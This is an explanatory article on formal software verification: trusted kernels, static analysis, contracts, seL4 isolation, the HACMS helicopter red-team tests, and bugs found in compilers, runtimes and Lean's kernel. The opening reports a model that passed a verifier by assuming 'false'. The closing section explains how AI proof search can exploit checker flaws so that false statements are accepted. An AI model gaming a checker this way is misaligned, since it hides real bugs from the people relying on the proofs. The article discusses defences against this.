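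The arrangement fails if the AI can change what the kernel is checking. Many verification tools let a user assume a statement without proof, which is useful while work is unfinished. An AI that assumes "false" can then derive anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to pass the verifier this way. So someone has to check the list of unproved assumptions as well as protect the specification from the AI.

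Some verifiers have no such kernel. Verus, which Philipp used for the Rust code, accepts a program when the SMT solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every formula Verus generates, so a bug in z3 could make Verus accept a faulty program. Philipp's agents modified z3 to produce certificates, which verified checkers used to confirm all 3,726 results that Verus had needed for 20 Rust packages. This and a check on how Verus had written the formulas together took about as long as the original verification. All the packages came from Philipp's own work, so the result doesn't show how well the method would cover other people's code.

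### What a check cannot guarantee

A checker stops wrong answers from getting through, which is a safety property, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will find an answer. A solver could stop without one, or give a correct answer with a certificate that the checker can't accept. When Philipp's agents tested certificates for clingo, a solver for rule-based logic problems, 31 of 15,693 runs produced no valid proof. Those answers may have been correct, but the checker couldn't confirm them.

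Checking the output doesn't guarantee an answer in time either. A SAT solver with a poor heuristic might run for a century before finishing a valid log. Developers can set a time limit and prepare a fallback. For example, a school could keep last year's timetable if the program hasn't produced a valid new one by August. Developers then have to show that the fallback is acceptable, since last year's timetable may include a teacher who has left.

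An answer can pass the check and still be poor. CompCert's checker would accept a register allocation that kept almost every variable in slow memory, as long as each instruction got the right values. A certificate of optimality, where one is available, proves that no other answer is better, but only on the quantity being optimised. The shortest route on a map may still go through a neighbourhood the driver wants to avoid.

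### When there is no cheap check

For some tasks, a program can't check an answer because the relevant facts are outside the computer. Suppose a medical program concludes from a cough and a fever that a patient has pneumonia. A certificate could show that this conclusion follows from the program's rules and the recorded symptoms, but not that the rules are right or that the patient has pneumonia. Confirming the diagnosis might require an X-ray, and for some illnesses doctors may know only months later. The program can still check narrower requirements, such as never recommending a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

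Often the only definition of a correct search ranking is the heuristic's own scores, so a checker has no independent standard to compare the ranking with. Users can say whether they found what they wanted, but only after the program has shown them the results.

Strategy can be hard to check even when the rules and the goal are exact. In chess, "this move wins by force" has a precise meaning, but a certificate proving it has to give a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has 30 possible moves each time and the win takes ten rounds, there could be 30^10, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. Some positions have short proofs, because most of the opponent's moves lose quickly or lead to the same positions. For many others, nobody knows a proof that a computer could check in a reasonable time. A chess program can still verify that every move it plays is legal, but that check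 doesn't measure how good the move is.

A company deciding whether to enter a new market has a harder problem, because its competitors aren't limited to a fixed list of legal moves. A program could prove that a plan stays within the budget under the stated prices. But no certificate can show in advance whether the plan will succeed, because that depends on what other people do.

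## Partial proofs and how they combine

Most proofs about large programs are partial. Some establish a single property of the whole program, for example that it never divides by zero, but don't show whether the program does its job. Others establish everything that matters about one component, such as the code that unloads browser tabs, but don't cover the rest of the program.

Proofs about the same whole program are easy to combine. If one shows that the program never divides by zero and another that it never reads outside an array, the program does neither. Proofs about separate components are harder to combine, because each proof depends on the other components behaving in a certain way.

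### Flight-control software without run-time errors

Astrée is a tool for proving that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or out-of-bounds array access. Developers don't have to write a specification, because the C standard and the choice of processor already determine which operations count as errors.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, so it misses no run-time errors but can raise false alarms. Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. They set out to remove the false alarms for one family of control programs, which repeatedly read their inputs, compute their outputs and wait for the next clock tick.

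Their main program had 132,000 lines of C, or 75,000 after preprocessing. They developed the tool on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that nearly every alarm was false. They traced a sample of the alarms to information the analyser had lost, then extended the analyser to keep information of that kind. A single extension often removed dozens or hundreds of alarms. The total fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

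École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example of a lost fact, shortened here:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B)  Y = 1 / X;
```

The division is safe, because the program reaches it only when B is false, and then X is not 0. An analyser that keeps a separate interval for each variable records only that B may be true or false and that X may be 0, so it raises an alarm. Astrée also records that X is 0 if B is true and at least 1 if B is false.

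Digital filters, which smooth a signal, caused another kind of false alarm. In one of the École Normale Supérieure's examples, each output includes 1.5 times the previous output minus 0.7 times the one before. The outputs stay within about ±1,327. But an analyser that treats the two earlier outputs as independent must allow for one being large and positive while the other is large and negative. Its bound then grows by a factor of about 2.2 on each pass until an overflow seems possible. Astrée avoids this by using an ellipse to describe which pairs of successive outputs can occur.

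Tracking the relationship between every pair of variables would take too long. The program had over 21,000 variables, counting array elements separately, which makes about 220 million pairs. Astrée therefore looks for bounds on sums and differences only within small groups of variables that appear together in the code. It formed 2,600 groups, of which only 400 improved the result. The grouping rule is a heuristic, and a bad grouping can cause false alarms but can't make Astrée miss an error.

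According to the École Normale Supérieure, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors. This program also had 132,000 lines and was probably the same one. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus was using the tool on the A380's software by the end of 2004, before the aircraft's first flight. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that the analysis of the A380 code took 14 hours, again without false alarms, and mentions other programs of more than a million lines.

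These results depend on the kind of program. Astrée doesn't accept programs that use recursion or request memory while running, and users have to supply the range of some hardware inputs. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that its analyser can't handle most C programs precisely and efficiently. Miné and Delmas note that industry had deployed such analysers for sequential C but not for concurrent C, and they present an extension for concurrent programs. A web browser requests memory constantly and runs many threads, so the success at Airbus is little evidence that the analysis would work on one. The property proved is also narrow, and software that moved the rudder the wrong way could pass the analysis.

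### Memory-safe languages

Some programming languages give part of this guarantee to every program written in them. A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory, or using a block after freeing it. The compiler rejects some programs and adds checks to others, such as testing each array index before it is used. Java is memory-safe, so the overflow in binary search stopped Java programs with an error, whereas in C it could corrupt memory. Stopping is safer than corrupting memory on a desktop computer, but it may not be safer on a helicopter in flight.

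Languages need restrictions to achieve this. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) describes Ivory, an aircraft software language that compiles to C. Ivory has fixed-length arrays, no arithmetic on memory addresses and no null pointers, and its programs can't request more memory while they run.

Rust is less restrictive. Some tasks, such as controlling a hardware device or calling a C library, need operations that the compiler can't check, and Rust allows these inside blocks marked "unsafe". The whole program is then memory-safe only if those blocks are correct, so a proof has to cover them separately.

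Reading only the unsafe blocks may not be enough. Suppose a module implements a list that has room for 10 elements and records its current length. An unsafe block reads element i without a check, because i is always less than the length. If an ordinary function in the same module sets the length to 100 by mistake, the unsafe block can read outside the list, even though the compiler accepted the faulty function as safe. A proof must cover all the code that can change the length. Rust lets developers keep the length private to the module, so they can prove the module correct once and rely on that result in the rest of the program.

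### Contracts and the assume-guarantee rule

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, a list module might assume that nothing else changes its memory and guarantee that it never reads outside the list. Contracts extend Hoare's preconditions and postconditions to components that keep running and exchanging data.

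For a component M, the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ means that M satisfies the guarantee G in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption A. The simplest assume-guarantee rule combines two components:

```
⟨A⟩ M1 ⟨B⟩        ⟨B⟩ M2 ⟨C⟩
-----------------------------
      ⟨A⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨C⟩
```

The statement below the line follows from the two above it, and M1 || M2 means both components running together. If M1 guarantees B whenever A holds, and M2 guarantees C whenever B holds, then the two together guarantee C whenever A holds. B is no longer an assumption because M1 guarantees it.

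The rule limits how much developers have to prove again after a change. If they replace M1, they have to prove that the new version guarantees B under A, but the proof about M2 remains valid. M1 can contain any number of heuristics, as long as B holds whatever they output.

AGREE, a tool that Cofer and colleagues used for aircraft software, applies this kind of reasoning automatically. It tries to prove a system's contract from the contracts of its components. If it fails to find a proof, it produces a scenario in which every component satisfies its contract but the system violates its own. The system can also be a component of a larger one. The team used AGREE to check, among other things, that a helicopter never acts on a message from a ground station without the necessary level of authority. AGREE assumes that the smallest components satisfy their contracts, so the developers must establish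 this by other means, which for some components may be only testing.

### A braking example

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 10 m/s. It has three components:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Working conditions such as a clean lens | A distance reading every 0.1 s, wrong by at most 0.5 m |
| Controller | Such readings, a speed of 10 m/s and a first reading above 12 m | Braking starts at the first reading of 12 m or less, more than 10.5 m from the wall |
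| Brakes | A speed of 10 m/s when braking starts | The vehicle slows by 5 m/s every second |

A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 100/10 = 10 m here. It travels 10 × 0.1 = 1 m between two readings.

The last reading before the one that triggers the brakes was above 12 m, since otherwise the vehicle would already have braked. The sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 m, so the true distance was more than 11.5 m. At the next reading the vehicle is 1 m closer, which leaves more than 10.5 m. It needs 10 m to stop, so it stops with more than 0.5 m to spare.

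The proof also has to show that the vehicle brakes at all. The true distance falls by 1 m per reading, so it eventually reaches 11.5 m or less. The reading then can't be above 12 m, and the controller brakes.

Now suppose dirt on the lens makes the sensor wrong by up to 2 m. When the true distance is 10.1 m, the sensor can report 12.1 m, so the vehicle keeps going. At the next reading, the vehicle is 9.1 m from the wall. Even if it brakes immediately, it hits the wall at 3 m/s, because 10² − 2 × 5 × 9.1 = 9.

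The crash does not invalidate the proofs about the controller and the brakes. The controller's contract did not cover readings this inaccurate, and the brakes slowed the vehicle as specified. Engineers need to examine the sensor's contract. Whether the sensor meets it depends on lenses and dirt as well as code. The error is even harder to bound if a neural network estimates the distance from camera images.

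If the sensor error is at most e metres, the vehicle stops with more than 12 − e − 1 − 10 = 1 − e metres to spare, so it tolerates an error of up to 1 m. To tolerate an error of 2 m with the original margin, the controller would have to brake at a reading of 13.5 m. It would then sometimes brake when the wall was still 15.5 m away, compared with at most 12.5 m in the original design.

The calculation also assumes that the brakes act instantly. A delay of 0.1 s would add a metre to the stopping distance, which is more than the whole margin. A heuristic could set any speed up to 10 m/s, because a slower vehicle travels less far between readings and needs less room to stop.

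### Circular assumptions

Sometimes two components depend on each other. Suppose the sensor is accurate only at speeds up to 10 m/s, because vibration disturbs it above that. The speed controller, in turn, works out the speed from successive distance readings, so it keeps to the limit only if they are accurate. Their contracts might be:

- If the speed never exceeds 10 m/s, the readings are always accurate.
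- If the readings are always accurate, the speed never exceeds 10 m/s.

The two contracts together don't prove that the speed never exceeds 10 m/s. If the vehicle goes too fast from the start and the readings are inaccurate, neither assumption holds, so both contracts are satisfied.

The argument works if the contracts take account of time:

- If the speed has stayed within the limit up to a reading, that reading is accurate.
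- If all readings so far are accurate, the speed stays within the limit until the next reading.

The vehicle starts at rest, so the first reading is accurate. The speed therefore stays within the limit until the second reading, which makes that reading accurate too, and the same argument applies to every later reading. The first failure would have to be either a speed over the limit or an inaccurate reading, and each contract rules out one of these.

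This argument generally works for safety properties, because a violation happens at a definite moment. It fails for liveness. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each promises to cross at some point after the other has crossed. Both can wait forever without breaking a promise. We can prove that both cross only if one of them promises to go without waiting.

### Properties that don't add up

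Some properties can hold for every component separately and fail for the system.

A program deadlocks when its components wait for one another and none can continue. Suppose a logging component locks the log file and then the map file, while a backup component locks the map file and then the log file. Each finishes if it runs alone. If they run together, the logging component may hold the log file while the backup component holds the map file, and then both wait forever. A common remedy is a rule for the whole system, such as requiring every component to lock the log file before the map file.

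Separate proofs that each component meets its deadlines don't guarantee that the components will meet them together, because they share a processor. If navigation needs 60 milliseconds of every 100 and image processing needs 50, each meets its deadlines alone, but together they need 110. In the braking example, if a busy processor handled a reading only every 0.2 s, the vehicle would travel 2 m between readings and might then need 0.5 m more to stop than it had. The contracts therefore have to include each component's share of processor time, and someone has to check the total.

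Secrecy can fail even if the components never interact. Suppose one program adds a random digit to a secret digit and publishes only the last digit of the sum, while another program publishes the random digit. If the secret is 7 and the random digit is 5, the programs publish 2 and 5. Neither number alone reveals anything about the secret, but anyone who sees both can work out that it is 7.

Secrecy also differs from the safety and liveness properties in Alpern and Schneider's theory because it can't be judged one execution at a time, as division by zero can. A program keeps a secret only if an observer would have seen the same thing had the secret been different, so checking secrecy requires comparing executions. A program can therefore leak even if its specification permits everything it does. For example, if the specification allows either "yes" or "no" as an answer, a program can leak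 by answering "yes" exactly when the secret digit is 7.

### Isolation and the seL4 theorems

The assume-guarantee rule requires that components affect each other only in ways their contracts specify. A bug in the camera code could violate this by overwriting another component's data, such as the controller's 12 m threshold, just as a bug in an A* heuristic written in C could. Isolation prevents this by confining each component to its own memory and a few declared channels.

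The seL4 kernel enforces isolation with capabilities. A capability refers to an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and states what its holder may do with it. Programs can't forge capabilities, because the kernel stores them. Since a running system can contain tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, the proofs use a simpler policy, which lists the components and the permissions that each has over the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about seL4 and its use in aircraft, explains the main theorems:

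- Authority confinement: no component ever gains a permission that the policy doesn't give it.
- Integrity: whatever a component does, it can't modify data that the policy doesn't allow it to modify.
- Confidentiality: a component can't learn about another component's data or execution without permission.

In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues define integrity as a relation between the system's state before and after each kernel call. The running component may, for example, change its own data or deliver a message to a component waiting on a channel that the running component is allowed to use. If two successive steps each respect the policy, their combination does too, so the result extends to a whole run.

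The integrity theorem provides a contract for unverified components. Sewell and colleagues give the example of a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must never let information pass between the networks. It uses a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code, to route the data. A small manager shuts down that copy and starts a new one whenever the user switches networks. The theorem limits what Linux can change, whatever is in its code. The manager has enough authority to connect the two networks, so the theorem doesn't limit it in the same way, and it needs its own proof.

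The confidentiality proof by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in *seL4* assumes that every program outside the kernel is malicious and that these programs work together. The attackers know all the code, but not the contents of the parts of the system that the policy hides from them. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C and uses a definition of secrecy that carries over from the specification to the code. It also shows which kernel features can leak information. For example, some forms of message passing let the receiver signal back to the sender, so the theorem applies only if developers don't use those forms between isolated parts.

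The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing. If a program takes longer when a secret digit is 7, an attacker who times it may be able to find out the digit. Murray and colleagues argue that timing channels can't be completely eliminated on modern hardware. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, some properties have been proved only for certain processors and configurations of the kernel.

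### The HACMS helicopter trials

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested this approach on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A Red Team of professional attackers first tried to break into the original versions. The team took over the quadcopter easily and, according to Cofer and colleagues, compromised the helicopter's software within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

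The helicopter has a flight computer, which controls the actual flying, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and manages the camera. Boeing's engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages:

1. They ran all the existing software, including Linux, inside a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security yet.
2. They split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them.
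3. They replaced the parts responsible for communication, encryption and mission management with new components written in Ivory. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
4. They analysed the security of the whole system, using what they knew about each component and the isolation between them.

The Red Team then had six weeks to attack the helicopter, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. After their attacks from outside failed, they received full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. They also had the source code and all the documentation, but they couldn't get from the camera into the rest of the system.

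In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with people on board. In one attack, rogue camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. In another, a virus on a USB device tried to spread from the data logger and disable the camera. The attacks compromised some subsystems but didn't affect the aircraft's safe operation. In its final report, the Red Team found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed.

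The attack from inside the camera's virtual machine is the best evidence for isolation, because it started where the developers expected the defences to fail. The comparison with the original aircraft can't establish how much encryption, memory-safe code and isolation each contributed, because the engineers added all three together. One early attack on the quadcopter exploited unencrypted messages, and good encryption would probably have stopped it without any proof about the kernel.

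The engineers had theorems about the kernel and parts of the system's configuration, but they write that the link from these to the security of the whole helicopter "remains informal". DARPA makes a stronger claim, describing the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to remain stuck in the camera's partition. The flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no comparable proof, and the team relied on the mission computer to shield it from outside contact. The requirements also excluded radio jamming. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, lists a guarantee that the vehicle acts on authenticated messages it receives, but this doesn't help if jamming stops them from arriving.

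The approach has continued beyond HACMS. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports completing an initial integration of seL4 in work on mission software for autonomous aircraft.

### What an isolated component can still do

Isolation limits which data a component can change, but it doesn't ensure that the changes are correct. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer explains that the Little Bird helicopter's camera can lock on to a place on the ground and calculate its coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that place. If the system accepts those coordinates, faulty camera software could send the helicopter to the wrong place without breaking out of its virtual machine.

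The mission manager checks the data it receives from the camera. Such a check could reject coordinates in forbidden airspace, but a wrong position a few hundred metres away, in permitted airspace, might look as plausible as the right one. A heuristic that nobody has attacked can cause the same problem. The sensor that is wrong by 2 m writes only to its own output channel, so the integrity theorem still holds even though the vehicle hits the wall.

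Developers can reduce the harm a heuristic can do by giving it fewer permissions. For example, they could add an image-recognition program that can apply the vehicle's brakes but never release them. Its mistakes could never cancel the controller's decision to brake, so the original guarantee about the wall would still hold. But the program could mistake a shadow for a wall and stop the vehicle on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

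## The assumptions a proof rests on

The theorems about seL4, CompCert and the Signal library hold only if their trusted base is correct. Researchers have found errors in every kind of component in a trusted base: specifications, models of languages and machines, compilers, proof checkers, and unverified code that exchanges data with the verified part. They found these errors by testing verified programs as thoroughly as ordinary ones, reading the theorems closely, and, more recently, using AI models to look for flaws.

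### The specification

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one fails. The researchers found 16 bugs: 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools and 11 in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk.

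One error was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to ignore repeated requests. A network can deliver the same message twice, and if the message is "add 10 to the counter", the server should apply it only once. IronFleet's program did ignore repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and didn't consider this requirement part of the property they had set out to prove.

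Developers can look for such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and checking that its proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically, for example by disabling single statements. DeepMind's team used the same idea when it put two old bugs back into Signal's library.

A theorem can also be true and say nothing. SP1 Hypercube, made by the company Succinct Labs, runs programs written for RISC-V processors and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. It records each instruction as a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified 62 instructions in Lean. For each instruction, the theorem was supposed to show that any row satisfying the equations describes what the official RISC-V specification requires. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a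 Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counts complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62. The other 11 had various faults:

- The theorem about SLTI, which tests whether a number is less than a constant, assumed that one entry in the row was 0 and also that it was 1. Someone had copied a line from a neighbouring proof. No row meets both conditions, so the theorem covered no cases.
- Six instructions that load data from memory had unfinished proofs. For four of them, the theorem also stated the wrong rule, which loaded one byte instead of two or four.
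- Three instructions had no theorem.
- The theorem about the jump instruction JALR assumed away the inputs on which SP1 was wrong.

JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 4,001, the program should continue at 4,000. SP1 didn't set the digit to 0 and required the sum to be divisible by 4, so it crashed on 4,001. The theorem's hypotheses included the same requirement, so the theorem was true but didn't apply to any input for which setting the digit to 0 changes the address.

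A standard suite of RISC-V tests exposed the JALR bug. An AI-assisted audit, which listed every theorem's assumptions and conclusion, then found the contradictory hypotheses and the wrong rules. The practical consequences were small. SLTI had worked correctly, compilers almost never produce the problematic jumps, and Succinct fixed JALR in its next release. Still, no proof checker could have caught the SLTI mistake, because the proof was valid, as anything follows from contradictory hypotheses.

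### The compiler and the runtime

Many proofs are about source code, which a compiler then translates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, measured how far that translation can be trusted. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed overflow.

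"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu miscompiled a function that tested whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. A proof about the function's source code would have been correct, but it would not have held for the compiled code that people ran.

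A compiler can also break a property that the C standard doesn't cover. To prevent timing attacks, programmers often write cryptographic code so that a secret never affects which instructions run. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, explains that a compiler may rearrange such code so that the secret does affect which instructions run. His company, Cryspen, therefore offers no formal guarantee against timing attacks for the compiled versions of its libraries.

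Compiled programs also rely on a runtime, which is library code for basic tasks such as reserving memory. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a test of lean-zip found a flaw in Lean's runtime. Lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. The tester gave Claude the code without the theorems or documentation, so that the model wouldn't give up early on a program it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs.

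The fuzzers found no memory error in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for information about the array. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23, which is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in binary search. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the program read data into them as if they had room for n. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the error, which was present in every version of Lean 4 at the time.

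### The model of the language and the machine

A verified compiler removes the need to trust the compiler's translation, but its proof relies on a model of the processor. Yang and colleagues found an error in CompCert's model of PowerPC processors. CompCert could produce an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of stack, the memory a program uses for function calls, but the instruction's 16-bit field for this number only holds values from −32,768 to 32,767. The model left out this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler to reject numbers that didn't fit. The assembler did reject them, so the error stopped the compilation instead of producing a wrong program.

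Verdi's proof implicitly assumed unlimited stack memory, so it didn't rule out a crash in a function that Verdi's developers had generated from verified code. When a server that had been offline requested the entries it had missed, another server ran this function, which called itself once per entry. If more than 500,000 entries were missing, the function used up the stack and the server crashed. The returning server could then send the same request to the other servers, crashing each in turn until the whole system was down.

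Sometimes developers assume a fact about the machine because their tools can't prove it. SP1's proofs include an axiom that certain memory-protection checks always succeed, because the official RISC-V model performs them in a loop too long for Lean to evaluate. Gunton considers this assumption true of SP1, but a reader has to find each such axiom and judge it separately.

### Unverified code next to the verified part

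When Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, its proof did not cover the front end, which reads the C code and converts it into an internal form. They found six bugs there that produced wrong programs. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x), which should always be true because (1 && x) is either 0 or 1. The front end wrongly treated the comparison as unsigned and the verified stages translated it correctly, so −1 became a very large positive number and the result was false.

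The 11 connection bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found arose where the surroundings of a verified protocol did not meet the assumptions of its proof. Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but the code around it sent messages by UDP, which can lose or duplicate them. If an old update arrived a second time, a server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. Verdi's backup code erased the old copy of the server's state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost data. Both protocol proofs were valid, but nobody had shown that their assumptions held.

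The lean-zip test found a similar gap. No theorems covered the code that opens ZIP archives. That code read the stated size of the contents from the file and requested that much memory without comparing it with the size of the file itself. A tiny archive with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size first.

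Bhargavan reports the same pattern over a longer period. HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, and about 1,800 lines of unverified C (1.3% of the total) that adapt it to different platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the adapting code, such as in the order a processor stores the bytes of a number. Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, has had one bug in a substitute for a processor-specific instruction and another in an unverified wrapper around HACL*. As of February 2026, nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, but the library was young and much of it was still unverified.

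### The proof checker

The three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the software that verified IronFleet. Two could make that software accept incorrect programs, one of them when the operating system sent it a signal, such as a request to stop. The third prevented verification. These errors were in the tools around the logic. A flaw in the logical core of a proof assistant received much more attention in July 2026.

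On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof contained no steps marked as unfinished. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

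The proof exploited a bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the bug to a short proof of "false" and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. Lean users can define new types of data in terms of others, such as a tree that contains a list of smaller trees. For these nested definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If a parameter of the definition appeared in none of its data fields, the kernel left it out of the auxiliary type and never checked it. A proof could use an ill-formed expression for that parameter and derive "false" from it. Lean's normal front end rejects such expressions, so exploiting the bug required a program that bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

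Nanoda did check the parameter, but the older version had an unrelated flaw: it didn't check the name of a type in one kind of expression. The false proof used such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel ignored. Jeremy Chen had reported Nanoda's flaw, and Nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

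The same kind of search exposed more flaws. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a different kernel bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three further ways to prove "false", all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models.

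One of these involved the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. The kernel's equality test never accepts two different expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. It could therefore accept a = b and b = c but reject a = c. The record grouped all three together, so the kernel would accept a = c if it had already tested the other two pairs. A proof built to exploit this change in result created a definition with inconsistent parts and derived "false" from it.

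The other two were a faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition, and a 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean's developers also stopped building it with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in those versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. Verifiers for neural networks have had similar trouble with rounding errors. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle.

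Some checkers have no small core to protect them. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, for example, has no correctness proof of its own. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in it by having an AI model attempt informal correctness proofs of its code. Linux developers had patched the bug that the researchers described in detail. Some bugs in a checker only make it reject safe programs, so the count alone doesn't measure the danger. The same method found several dozen problems in the Rust compiler's type checks, which Rust programs rely on for memory safety. One of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust use memory after freeing it.

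### When proof search finds flaws in the checker

An AI system that searches for a proof looks for anything the checker will accept. A valid proof may be the easiest thing to find when the statement is true, but when the statement is false no valid proof exists, so the search can succeed only by finding an exploit.

Suppose a company asks an AI to prove 1,000 statements about its software, and 20 of them are false because the software has bugs. With a sound proof checker, more computing time can only produce more valid proofs. If the checker has a flaw, more computing time also makes the AI more likely to find it and use it to get the false statements accepted, which would hide the bugs the company wanted to find. The AI doesn't need to intend any deception, because a search that rewards only acceptance rewards an exploit as much as a valid proof.

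The flaws reported by Selsam weaken, but don't refute, the argument that people can accept proofs from an untrusted AI because the kernel checks them. Triggering the flaws requires input built for that purpose, so ordinary Lean code is very unlikely to do it. Users can also run old proofs through a repaired checker, which would expose any that depended on the flaws.

The usual defence is to check a proof with several independent programs. Compilers offer some evidence that this works against accidental errors. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. A deliberate search is harder to stop, because it can combine a different flaw in each checker, as the Collatz proof did. Independently written checkers also sometimes share a flaw. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) and the postmortem give the following picture:

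| Flaw in Lean's kernel or runtime | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter in nested types | Nanoda checked it, but its older version had a separate flaw. lean4lean had copied the official kernel's method and shared the flaw |
| Record of equal expressions | Nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Test for propositions | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would not |
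| Overflowing counter | Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

Every alternative had problems, but to exploit any of the flaws, an attacker would have had to get past at least one checker that worked differently. The developers recommend comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. It protected against the bug that Hulin found, because that exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel, but it did not protect against the July bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises people who face malicious proofs to also use the latest version of Nanoda.

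Developers can also test whether checkers reject bad proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* supplies a definition of the whole numbers with a false rule for computing with them. A correct checker derives the rule independently and compares it with the one supplied, but a faulty checker might compare the supplied rule with itself, accept it and let the proof derive "false". In Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental variant of Nanoda rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of 102 good ones. Such tests mostly guard against known kinds of mistake, so an AI looking for new kinds might still find one.

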